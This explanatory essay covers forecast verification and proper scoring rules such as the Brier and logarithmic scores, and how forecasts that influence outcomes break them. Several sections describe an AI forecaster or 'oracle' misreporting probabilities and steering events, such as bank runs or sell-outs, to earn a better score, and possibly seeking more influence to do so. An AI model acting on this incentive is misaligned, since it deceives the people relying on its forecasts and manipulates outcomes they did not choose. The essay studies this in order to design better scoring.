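# Can forecast verification reward calibration without tempting a forecaster to steer outcomes?

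## What forecast verification measures, and what changes when forecasts have influence

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened and summarizing the comparison in a score. Meteorologists developed many of its tools, because a weather service issues probabilities every day ("70% chance of rain") and soon learns how each one turned out. The same tools work for forecasts of elections, epidemics and bank failures. The forecaster, who may be a person, an institution or an AI system, states the probabilities. The evaluator chooses the score and uses it to pay or train the forecaster.

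Evaluators usually want calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Scores that encourage calibrated forecasts go back to 1950. They work well when the forecast doesn't affect the event, but often it does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the examples of a forecast of high traffic that sends drivers onto other roads and a grim economic outlook that changes what investors do. A forecaster with that kind of influence can improve its score either by knowing more or by steering events towards an outcome that is easy to predict.

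The question hardly arose for rain forecasts. It has become more pressing because developers now use verification scores as training targets, so a score shapes the forecaster as well as measuring its performance. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), the World Meteorological Organization's account of a workshop of more than 200 experts, reports that many AI weather systems train on scores that meteorologists once computed only after the forecasts were made. Training on some scores leads to maps that are too smooth, while training on others leads to forecasts of too much rain.

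Language models now learn forecasting in a similar way. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real-world events, with its forecasting score as the reward. Its score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes forecasting agents trained on a similar reward, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) varies only the scoring rule used in training. The training questions in *AlphaBet* had already resolved, so no forecast could have changed an answer. If a developer trains a model on forecasts that people read and act on before the event, those forecasts could change the outcomes.

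### The Brier score and hedging

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. A forecaster may therefore end up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He thought this was hard or perhaps impossible to achieve in general, but argued that it could be done for forecasts stated as probabilities.

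The score that now carries Brier's name is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. One forecast then scores

(p − y)²

and a set of forecasts scores the average. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so the figures in the 1950 paper are twice as large as today's.)

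In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson define hedging as stating any probability other than the one the forecaster believes. A score is proper if hedging cannot improve the score the forecaster expects, and strictly proper if hedging always makes it worse.

An evaluator can easily pick a score that fails this test. Suppose the evaluator uses the absolute difference between p and y, without squaring it, and the forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. The expected difference is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if the forecaster says 70%, but 0.30 if it says 100%, so the forecaster scores best by claiming to be certain when it is not.

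Squaring the gap repairs this. If the event's true probability is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls p, which appears only in the squared error (p − q)². This error is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the outcome uncertainty, or the variance of the event. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event has an even chance, and falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. The usual argument treats this term as a constant, and most of the problems with influence arise when the forecaster can change it.

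### Murphy's decomposition

The same algebra applies to a whole record of forecasts. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

Murphy's own derivation was long, but a short one needs two steps. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Let P be the probability stated in a group, h the frequency with which the event happened in that group, and H the frequency over the whole record. By the identity above, with h in place of q, the average score inside a group is (P − h)² + h(1 − h). Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its number of forecasts, gives

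Brier score = average of (P − h)² + average of h(1 − h).

The second step is a standard fact about variance: the total equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them. For yes-or-no outcomes this reads

H(1 − H) = average of h(1 − h) + average of (h − H)².

Solving for the average of h(1 − h) and substituting it gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = average of (P − h)² − average of (h − H)² + H(1 − H).

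The average of (P − h)² is the calibration error, which is zero when every stated probability matches the frequency that followed. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability". The average of (h − H)² is the resolution, which measures how far the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is unlikely. Higher resolution lowers the score. H(1 − H) is the outcome uncertainty of the whole record.

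In a hypothetical set of twenty forecasts, the forecaster said 80% ten times, and the event happened on seven of those occasions. The forecaster said 20% the other ten times, and the event happened on three of them. Overall, the event happened half the time.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency | Squared calibration gap | Squared distance from overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
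| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Calibration error is 0.01, resolution is 0.04 and outcome uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. Scoring the twenty forecasts one at a time and averaging gives the same number.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains these parts without a variance formula. The method scores three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes: the forecasts as issued, a corrected set that replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability, and a constant set that always states the event's overall frequency. In the example, these score 0.22, 0.21 and 0.25. Calibration error is how much worse the issued forecasts score than the corrected ones (0.22 − 0.21). Resolution is how much better the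 corrected forecasts score than the constant ones (0.25 − 0.21). Outcome uncertainty is the constant forecasts' score (0.25).

Calibration and resolution are separate qualities. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that an evaluator can always correct poor calibration afterwards by relabelling the forecasts, but relabelling cannot add resolution. A forecaster who had said 50% on all twenty occasions would have had perfect calibration but no resolution, because the forecasts would not have distinguished one occasion from another. Brier's paper tabulates 85 rain forecasts, and rain followed only half of those that gave a probability of 80% or more. He also warned that a good match between stated and observed probabilities would not by itself show how useful the forecasts were.

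With few forecasts, a calibration error can also arise by chance. If each event has an 80% chance of happening, there is about a one-in-three chance that seven or fewer out of ten will happen. A forecaster whose stated probabilities are correct should expect a calibration error of about 0.016 (0.8 × 0.2 / 10) in groups of ten such forecasts, which is more than the 0.01 in the example.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the decomposition from squared error to every strictly proper score, replacing the variance with a measure of uncertainty specific to each score.

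Outcome uncertainty depends only on the events. Zhu and Ebert write that it has "nothing to do with forecast quality". Rain may be harder to predict on a monsoon coast than in a desert, but no forecaster deserves credit or blame for that difference. Including outcome uncertainty in the score does no harm if the forecaster cannot affect the weather, because it adds the same amount whatever the forecast.

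Suppose the forecasts in the example influenced the events, so that the event happened on nine of the ten 80% occasions and on one of the ten 20% occasions. Calibration error stays at 0.01, and outcome uncertainty stays at 0.25 because the event still happens half the time overall. Resolution rises from 0.04 to 0.16, and the Brier score falls from 0.22 to 0.10. The forecaster appears much more discerning, though it may know no more than before. If its influence had instead made the event common on all twenty occasions, the score would have improved through lower outcome uncertainty. In both cases the individual events become more predictable, and the record of forecasts and outcomes does not show whether foresight or influence is responsible.

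### Forecasts that move their own outcomes

The theory of proper scores sets this possibility aside by assumption, mostly without saying so. Boeken and colleagues found an explicit statement in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". (The principal is the evaluator.)

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes. They model the forecaster's influence with a function f, so that after the forecaster publishes a probability p, the event's true probability is q = f(p). For rain, f is constant because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. They assume that the forecaster knows f and the evaluator does not, which seems reasonable when the evaluator hired or built a capable forecaster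 because it knows more.

When a forecast can influence the outcome, honesty needs a new definition because there is no longer a single true probability to report. Oesterheld and colleagues use the fixed point, a forecast p that equals f(p), the probability of the event once p is published. They reason that if p and f(p) can be far apart, a reader who sees "30%" learns little about the actual risk.

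The idea goes back at least to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a social scientist could publish a correct prediction about people who would react to it. They concluded that this was possible under fairly mild conditions. If f is continuous, there is at least one forecast p for which f(p) = p. If the slope of f also stays between -1 and 1, so that changing the forecast changes f(p) by a smaller amount, there is only one such forecast.

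If the probability of an outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no honest forecast. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised Covid-19 example in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without distancing the outbreak is certain. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak and any other forecast guarantees it, so no published probability can be correct.

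There may also be several honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, while depositors read the paper and decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, f has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Each forecast would be true if published, but they do not all score the same. At a fixed point the squared error is zero, so the expected Brier score is q(1 − q), or 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. An AI that published only true forecasts and otherwise optimized only its Brier score would avoid 60%. It would be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though a bank run is unlikely under the first forecast and likely under the second.

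The certainty incentive is the gain in expected score from making the outcome itself more predictable. It matters for an old proposal in AI safety, the "oracle", a system that only makes predictions and does not autonomously pursue goals. An oracle that scores better in a more predictable world has an incentive to influence events. This is true even if it has no intentions, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever outputs received more reward, including any that received it by influencing events.

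### A concert that may sell out

A smaller case is easier to compute with. A ticket site publishes the probability that a concert will sell out. Fans who read a high number buy sooner, so the forecast helps to fill the hall. Let the true probability be

f(p) = 0.8 + 0.25(p − 0.8).

The general form, a straight line through the fixed point, comes from *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post by Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld on the Alignment Forum, a forum for AI alignment research. The slope, here 0.25, is the influence strength, so raising the forecast by four percentage points raises the true chance by one. If the site publishes 0%, the concert still has a 60% chance of selling out, and if it publishes 100%, the chance is 85%. The only fixed point is 80%, so an honest site publishes 80%.

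With influence, the expected Brier score becomes (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). The published number now appears in both parts.

| Published forecast | True probability | Squared error | Outcome uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1744 | 0.180 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 82.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1444 | 0.150 |

The forecasts of 70% and 90% are each 7.5 percentage points from the resulting chance of a sell-out, yet 70% scores worse than the honest forecast and 90% scores better. Overstating the chance adds a small penalty for error, but it also makes a sell-out more likely, which reduces the penalty for uncertainty by a larger amount. The site can therefore improve its score by misleading its readers and influencing the outcome.

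Sell-outs are fairly harmless, but the arithmetic would be the same for the bank. An evaluator might want to fix two separate faults, and a scheme that fixes one may not fix the other. The first is false reporting, as when the site publishes 90% but the true figure is 82.5%. The second is steering, which occurs in the bank example even when every published number is true.

### The question of a "skill-free" score

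In 2023, a reader commenting on the Alignment Forum post suggested changing the score to remove the incentive toward certainty. The reader accepted that proper scores fail for influential forecasters, but would be "a little surprised" if nobody could construct a "skill-free" score, which gives no extra reward for extreme probabilities.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the best expected score for an event of probability q is q(1 − q), which a forecaster gets by reporting q honestly. This is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.16 for an event at 80%, 0.09 at 90% and zero for a certainty, so a forecaster that can influence events gains by moving their probabilities towards 0 or 1. The reader asked whether another score could have the same best expected value for every probability. With such a score, a forecaster would have no reason to prefer a nearly certain concert to a doubtful one.

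The reader thought the slope of that plot served a useful purpose, so flattening it would probably break something else, most likely the incentive to report one's true belief. The reader also wondered where a forecaster's skill would come from if the score did not reward it, and tentatively suggested letting the system learn from observation in one mode and issue its forecasts in another. Prediction markets, which pay traders for improving on the previous price, did not seem to solve the problem, because a trader who can affect the event has the same temptation to steer it.

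The reader was right to worry about honesty under scores that grade each forecast separately, because no such score can be both flat and strictly proper. A natural next step is to subtract a baseline's score, as meteorologists do when they compute skill scores. The reader suggested "batch statistics", which means collecting many forecasts, sorting them by the stated probability or by whether the event happened, and scoring the whole set at once. This has some appeal because calibration is a property of sets of forecasts. But even when proposing it, the reader suspected that a forecaster would always benefit from knowing which statements were going to come true, and could then misreport its beliefs to produce a good calibration curve.

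## The Brier and logarithmic scores

All strictly proper scores share a shape that produces the certainty incentive and prevents them from being flat when they score single forecasts. The usual examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes both as proper.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 80% scores log 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and log 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. Higher is better, and putting a minus sign in front of the Brier score makes higher better there too. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers of large language models already train on the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, under the name cross-entropy loss.

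### The curve behind every proper score

Write S(p, q) for the expected score of a forecast p when the event's true probability is q. In work that extends results by McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971), Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that a score for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when it has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

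where G is a convex function and g(p) is its slope at p. (They allow infinite penalties only for a forecaster who was certain and wrong.) A convex curve bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it never runs below the curve. The score is strictly proper when G is strictly convex, which means that the curve has no straight stretches.

| Score | G(p) | Slope g(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, sign reversed | −p(1 − p) | 2p − 1 |
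| Logarithmic | p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) | log(p / (1 − p)) |

A plot of the convex curve G over the probabilities from 0 to 1 illustrates the formula. By publishing p, the forecaster picks the line tangent to the curve at p, and its expected score is the height of that line at the true probability q. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the highest score possible at q is the height of the curve there, which the forecaster gets by publishing q.

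If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.21 under the Brier score. The expected score for a forecast of 90% lies on the line that touches the curve at 0.9, where the height is −0.09 and the slope is 0.8. At 0.7, the height of that line is −0.09 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.25. The expected score is therefore 0.04 lower than for an honest forecast, which is the square of the forecast's error, 0.2².

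Conversely, every proper score produces a convex curve, so an evaluator cannot avoid the convexity by designing a different one. For any fixed forecast, the expected score is an average of the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by q and 1 − q, so it is a straight line in q. Under a proper score, an honest forecaster gets the highest of these lines at every q, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex.

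At an honest forecast p = q, the second term of the formula vanishes and the forecaster earns G(q). A strictly convex curve is highest at one of its ends. For both of these scores the two ends are equally high:

| True probability | Brier, honest forecast | Logarithmic, honest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| 90% | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Evaluators have good reason to want this slope, because convexity guarantees that better information raises the expected reward. A forecaster who could find out in advance whether an 80% event will happen would correctly forecast 100% or 0%, raising its expected Brier reward from −0.16 to 0. But a forecaster who could make the same event certain would also gain 0.16, without learning anything. The reward for knowledge and the certainty incentive come from the same curve, so flattening it removes both.

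### Which fixed point the forecaster prefers

If a forecaster can choose among several fixed points, it scores G(p) at each one. Because G is strictly convex, a fixed point between two others always scores worse than at least one of them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes, the forecaster always scores best at either the lowest or the highest fixed point.

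A symmetric score treats "yes" and "no" alike, so its curve is symmetric around 50%. The forecaster therefore prefers whichever fixed point is nearest to 0 or 1. In the bank example, the forecaster rates 10% and 90% equally and prefers both to 60%.

Asymmetric scores can break the tie in favor of the better or the worse outcome. The function G(p) = p² is strictly convex and so gives a strictly proper score. With it, the three honest forecasts earn 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, and the AI does best by announcing a 90% chance of a run, which makes a run 90% likely. With G(p) = (1 − p)², the ranking reverses and the AI does best by announcing 10%.

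The first of these scores is the ordinary Brier reward plus a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens. The bonus is harmless for a forecaster without influence, who gets the same bonus whatever the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery note more generally that a strictly proper score remains strictly proper after adding a term that depends only on the outcome. But if the forecaster can influence whether a bank run happens, the bonus rewards causing one.

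An evaluator who knew which outcome was better could use such a bonus deliberately, but would have to judge each question separately. An evaluator could also introduce a bonus by accident. Gneiting and Raftery cite the decision theorist Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric scores do not always reward skill appropriately, and that asymmetric ones suit some forecasting problems better. That argument is not about influence, but the choice of curve would still determine which fixed point an influential forecaster prefers.

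Another response is to ask for a set of probabilities instead of a single number. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes an oracle that answers this way, and includes a version that treats all self-fulfilling values even-handedly. If the answer has no effect on the event, the set contains only the usual single estimate. For the bank, an even-handed answer would have to cover 10%, 60% and 90%. That would be honest, but depositors would learn little about whether to withdraw their money.

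### Why a flat score cannot be strictly proper

A flat score would pay an honest forecaster the same amount, c, whatever the event's probability. The formula rules out a useful one in two lines:

If G(q) = c for every q, the slope g(p) is zero for every p between 0 and 1, so S(p, q) = c + 0 × (q − p) = c, whatever the forecast.

The evaluator could still fine a forecaster who said exactly 0% or 100% and was wrong. All other forecasts would earn the same, so the forecaster would have no reason to say 80% rather than 30%.

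*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses audits to give a forecaster on a fixed salary a reason to be honest. The forecaster faces an expected penalty that grows as its report moves away from the honest one. Reporting honestly is then best for the forecaster, because the penalty is the only part of the payment it can change. The scheme relies entirely on the auditor, who needs some way to tell that a report was false. Chan suggests that a court could subpoena a financial institution's documents, but finds it unclear how anyone would impose a comparable penalty on an algorithm. If audits are added to a strictly proper score instead, the forecaster's best report moves closer to the honest probability as the penalty grows, but no finite penalty makes the two equal unless the honest probability is 0, 50% or 100%.

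Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility for conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each action that people might take in response. Their theorem applies to any score under which a slightly false forecast of an easily predicted event scores better than an honest forecast of a less predictable one. The Brier score is an example, since forecasting 85% for an event with a 90% chance has an expected penalty of 0.0925, while forecasting 80% for an event with an 80% chance has an expected penalty of 0.16. Under any such score, people could respond to forecasts in a way that makes misreporting improve the forecaster's expected score, even though the conditional forecast may have a single correct answer.

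### The concert forecast that scores best

The ticket site's honest forecast was 80%, and 90% scored better. To find the best forecast of all, let d be the amount by which the site overstates the fixed point, so that p = 0.8 + d. The true probability of a sell-out is then q = 0.8 + 0.25d, and the expected Brier loss, with lower better again, is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = (0.75d)² + (0.8 + 0.25d)(0.2 − 0.25d) = 0.16 − 0.15d + 0.5d².

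This is lowest at d = 0.15. The site should publish 95%, which makes the true probability 83.75%.

| Published forecast | True probability | Squared error | Outcome uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 90% | 82.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1444 | 0.1500 |
| 95% | 83.75% | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1500 |

The site improves its score by about 7% and gives its readers a forecast that is 11.25 percentage points too high. Its steering raises the chance of a sell-out by only 3.75 points.

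The penalty for misreporting grows with the square of d, while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in proportion to d. For a small enough exaggeration, the gain is therefore larger, however weak the influence. If the influence strength were 0.01 instead of 0.25, the site would still do best by exaggerating, though only by about 0.3 points. Chan proves that under linear influence, for every strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike, some report near the honest one has a better expected score, unless the honest probability is 0, 50% or 100%.

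### A general formula for the gap

The same calculation works for any straight-line influence of slope α. It is useful to let the weight on outcome uncertainty vary as well, because some schemes for removing the certainty incentive work by reducing it. Call the weight w, so that the expected loss is

(p − q)² + w q(1 − q).

The Brier score has w = 1. When the forecaster raises p slightly, q rises α times as much, so the gap p − q grows at the rate 1 − α. At the best forecast between 0 and 1, a small change makes no difference to the loss, which gives

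2(p − q)(1 − α) + wα(1 − 2q) = 0,

and therefore

p − q = wα(2q − 1) / (2(1 − α)).

For the concert, w = 1, α = 0.25 and q = 0.8375. The gap is 0.25 × 0.675 / 1.5 = 0.1125, as before.

The gap is zero if the forecaster has no influence (α = 0), if the outcome ends up at an even chance (q = 0.5), or if outcome uncertainty has no weight (w = 0). An evaluator would like w = 0, but cannot get it by scoring each forecast separately. The expanded loss contains the term (1 − w)q². The expected score on a single outcome must be linear in q, so this term must vanish, which requires w = 1. To use a smaller weight, the evaluator needs more information about q than a single yes-or-no outcome provides.

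The formula also covers forecasts that partly defeat themselves. Chan gives the example of an election forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters stay at home. Suppose that concert fans who see a high number assume the tickets have gone and give up, with α = −0.25. The site then does best by publishing 75%, which makes the true chance 81.25%. It understates the chance because more fans buy tickets when the published number is lower. A reader who knows that a forecaster wants certainty therefore cannot correct for the bias without knowing which way people respond.

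Under the Brier score, the formula for the gap holds only while α is below one half. When α is larger, the gain from certainty outweighs the penalty for error however extreme the forecast, so the best forecast is 0% or 100%. In the concert example, the threshold is lower because the fixed point is already high. Once α passes about 0.29, the site's best forecast is a 100% chance of a sell-out.

The site still exaggerates under the logarithmic score, but less than under the Brier score. The penalty for a confident mistake grows without limit, so a forecaster never says 100% unless the event really will be certain. For the concert, the best forecast under this score is about 87%, and the true probability is then about 82%. The gap is a little over 5 points, less than half the gap under the Brier score.

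### How often an honest forecast is best

Oesterheld and colleagues show that other kinds of influence, like the concert's straight line, almost never give an honest forecast the best score. If the influence function f is drawn at random, the probability that a fixed point earns the best score is zero under their assumptions.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The score is strictly proper, its curve and the function f are both smooth, and the random draw gives zero probability to any particular value or slope of f. The result covers only forecasts strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not rule out honest reports of 0 or 1. It also does not apply to the rain forecaster, whose f is assumed to have a slope of zero everywhere.

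To see why, consider how the expected score changes as the forecast p moves:

rate of change = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

Here g′ measures how sharply the curve G bends, and f′ is the slope of the influence. At the best forecast between 0 and 1, the rate of change is zero. If that forecast is also a fixed point, then f(p) = p, so the first term is zero and the second must be too. Either the forecaster has no influence at exactly that point, or the fixed point is where G is lowest, which is 50% for the Brier score. Both are coincidences that a random draw has no chance of producing.

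Rearranging the same equation gives a limit on the error. If the best forecast is strictly between 0 and 1, its distance from the resulting probability is the slope of the influence multiplied by |g(p)| / g′(p), the steepness of the curve divided by its bend. For the Brier score that ratio is at most one half, so an influence strength of α allows an error of at most α/2. For the logarithmic score the ratio is at most about 0.22. At the concert's influence strength, the limits are 12.5 percentage points for the Brier score and 5.6 for the logarithmic score, close to the actual errors of 11.25 and 5.4. The limits also hold when the best forecast is 0 or 1. With two outcomes, an evaluator can make the ratio arbitrarily small by using an exponential curve, though this has a practical drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

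A second bound limits how far the forecast can be from the fixed point. If the slope of f never exceeds some L below 1, the distance is at most the first bound divided by 1 − L. This bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case showing that no better bound is possible. In one version, the only fixed point is 80%, and f has a slope of 0.97 below that point and stays at 80% above it. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the true chance falls to 2.4%, and the expected Brier loss is 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast of 80%. The 0% forecast is nearly accurate, but publishing it makes the event very unlikely, when it would have had an 80% chance under the only honest forecast.

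### Simulations with two and five outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues also measured the size of these errors in simulations with two outcomes, where an event's probability depended linearly on the forecast. They varied the slope from 0 to 1 and let the fixed point lie anywhere. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest errors matched the theoretical limit for both scores. At the concert's slope of 0.25, the error under the Brier score is largest when the fixed point is about 83%. The forecaster then announces 100%, and the event has an 87.5% chance.

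For steeper slopes the errors became smaller again, but a small error can accompany a large shift in the probability. With a fixed point of 50% and a slope of 0.9, the forecaster's best report is 100% (or, equally, 0%), and the event then has a 95% chance. The error is only 5 points because the forecaster has moved the probability by 45 points. An evaluator who checked the forecaster's calibration would find it quite good.

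For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random worlds. In each world, they drew five random distributions over the outcomes, one for each outcome that the forecaster might declare certain. A less extreme forecast led to a weighted mixture of these distributions. They abandoned 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes, which left 948. The error is now a distance, the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities.

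| Distance of the best-scoring forecast from | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the resulting probabilities | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

The distance would be 0.100, for example, if the forecaster overstated one outcome's probability by nine percentage points and understated each of the others by a little over two. An error of that size could mislead someone making a decision, and the distance was at least 0.138 in a quarter of the runs.

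The strength of the influence had a correlation of only 0.31 with the error. The error also tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from an equal chance for all five outcomes, and this correlation was stronger, at 0.41. This fits the two-outcome formula, in which the gap depends on 2q − 1 as well as on α. The theoretical limit based on influence alone was loose, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average.

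These averages come from randomly generated worlds, and nobody has matched them to the influence of a real forecaster. Drawing the five distributions independently gives the forecaster a lot of influence, since declaring one outcome certain can produce a completely different world from declaring another. Most published forecasts probably have less effect. But the simulations cover only one forecast at a time, and a system that publishes thousands could accumulate influence.

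The simulated forecaster also knows exactly how people will respond and uses this to choose the forecast with the best expected score. A real forecaster would have to learn the response and could get it wrong. Training also may not produce a forecaster that takes the response into account. If a developer repeatedly refits a system to past outcomes and treats those outcomes as given, the system can settle on a fixed point.

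The influence strength also stays fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open how much computing power an AI forecaster would use to increase it, but the concert example suggests that the forecaster would have an incentive to do so. At an influence strength of 0.25, the site's lowest possible expected loss is 0.149. If it could double its influence to 0.5, perhaps by attracting more readers, it could publish 100%, raise the chance of a sell-out to 90% and reduce its expected loss to 0.100.

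## Forecasters paid on outcomes they could affect

In theory, any forecaster with influence has an incentive to steer outcomes. It is harder to establish whether people and AI systems act on that incentive, because few of them are both scored by a formal rule and able to affect what they forecast. In small training experiments, AI forecasters have learned to manipulate outcomes. Outside such simplified settings, the closest evidence concerns workers who predict their own hours, companies that predict their own earnings, gamblers who bet on thermometer readings, and language models that predict whether their own answers are right. Only the evidence on language models combines a proper scoring rule with measured behaviour.

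### Workers who predict their own hours

In *Predicting Own Action* (2014), Oka, Todo and colleagues designed a payment scheme for someone who hires people online to photograph a place and wants to know in advance when they will turn up. Each worker states a probability of working by day and a probability of working at night. The next day, the worker sees the weather, decides when to work, and receives a reward that depends on the stated probabilities and the actual choice. The worker fully controls the outcome, since the forecast is about their own decision.

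In their example, the worker's preferences depend on the weather. The numbers are in the same units as the reward.

| Weather | Chance | Value of working by day | Value of working at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 70% | 10 | 0 |
| Cloudy | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| Rainy | 10% | 0 | 8 |

Without a reward, the worker would choose day if it is sunny and night if it rains, and would have no preference if it is cloudy. The work is then worth 8.8 on average.

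The reward comes from the spherical score, another strictly proper score. It equals a maximum reward M, multiplied by the probability that the worker gave to the action actually taken, and divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. A worker who honestly states a probability p of working by day expects

M √(p² + (1 − p)²).

This is smallest at an even chance and rises to M when the worker's choice is certain, so it has the same convex shape as the Brier and logarithmic curves. Three plans are worth comparing:

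| Plan | Stated chance of working by day | Average value of the work | Total if M = 5 | Total if M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin when cloudy | 80% | 8.8 | 12.92 | 17.05 |
| Work by day unless it rains | 90% | 8.8 | 13.33 | 17.86 |
| Always work by day | 100% | 8.0 | 13.00 | 18.00 |

With the smaller reward, the worker gives up the coin toss and loses nothing by it, because day and night are equally good under cloud. With the larger one, the worker announces a 100% chance of working by day and then works by day even in the rain, giving up night work worth 8 to collect a reward of 10. The worker switches to this strategy once M passes about 8.5.

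Every forecast in the table is true. The ticket site in the concert example misled its readers because the published number was its only means of influence. A worker can instead choose a plan and then report it accurately, and Oka and colleagues prove that an accurate report earns the most under any plan. They also prove that the best forecast overall is self-fulfilling, meaning the worker still wants to follow the plan after seeing the weather. If the score is not strictly proper, this fails for at least some workers. Direct control therefore removes the reason to report falsely but not the reason to steer outcomes, and a calibration check would not detect the steering by the worker who said 100% and stood in the rain.

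The employer may be happy with this, since the scheme exists to make workers predictable. However, the value of the work to the worker drops by 8 on a rainy day and by 0.8 on average. Oka and colleagues show that this loss cannot exceed the maximum reward, so an evaluator can limit the distortion by lowering that maximum. But a small reward also gives the worker little reason to forecast carefully.

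They then simulated workers with eight possible actions, whose value in each situation was a random number between 0 and 100. As the maximum reward rose from zero to 100, the workers planned on a narrower range of actions. They also became more likely to keep to that range in situations they had not foreseen.

Some of the simulated workers searched every possible plan, while others used a shortcut. Those using the shortcut started from what they would do without a reward, worked out the forecast that matched it, chose the best actions given that forecast, and repeated these steps until nothing changed. This took about two rounds on average and always earned more than 92% of the best possible total. The shortcut also left more actions open than the full search. A forecaster that optimizes less thoroughly may therefore steer less, even under the same scoring method.

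The workers were all simulated. They knew their own preferences exactly and cared only about the total, so the simulations show the consequences of the incentive but don't measure how strongly people respond to it. A person might find it absurd to photograph a building in the rain for the sake of a forecast, but Oka and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work about a worker who deliberately delays a project because it was forecast to be late.

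### Companies that predict their own earnings

Managers of public companies often forecast their company's earnings and later report what it earned. No formula scores the managers, but investors compare the two figures, and a shortfall can hurt the share price. The managers also have a lot of influence over the reported figure. *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management* (Kasznik, 1999) examines the link between such forecasts and earnings management, which means arranging a company's results to reach a desired figure.

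Suppose a manager has forecast earnings of $2.00 a share and the company is heading for $1.95. The manager could change the measurement by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills, which raises this year's reported profit without changing the business. Or the manager could change the outcome itself by postponing maintenance, which reduces this year's spending but may cost more later.

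The best-known evidence on which of these managers prefer comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, for which Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives. The executives said they would rather take economic actions that might do long-term harm than make accounting choices that the rules allow. One possible reason is the stigma that accounting fraud carried after Enron collapsed. If so, protecting the accounts from manipulation may have pushed managers to change the business instead, which could well be the more expensive form of steering.

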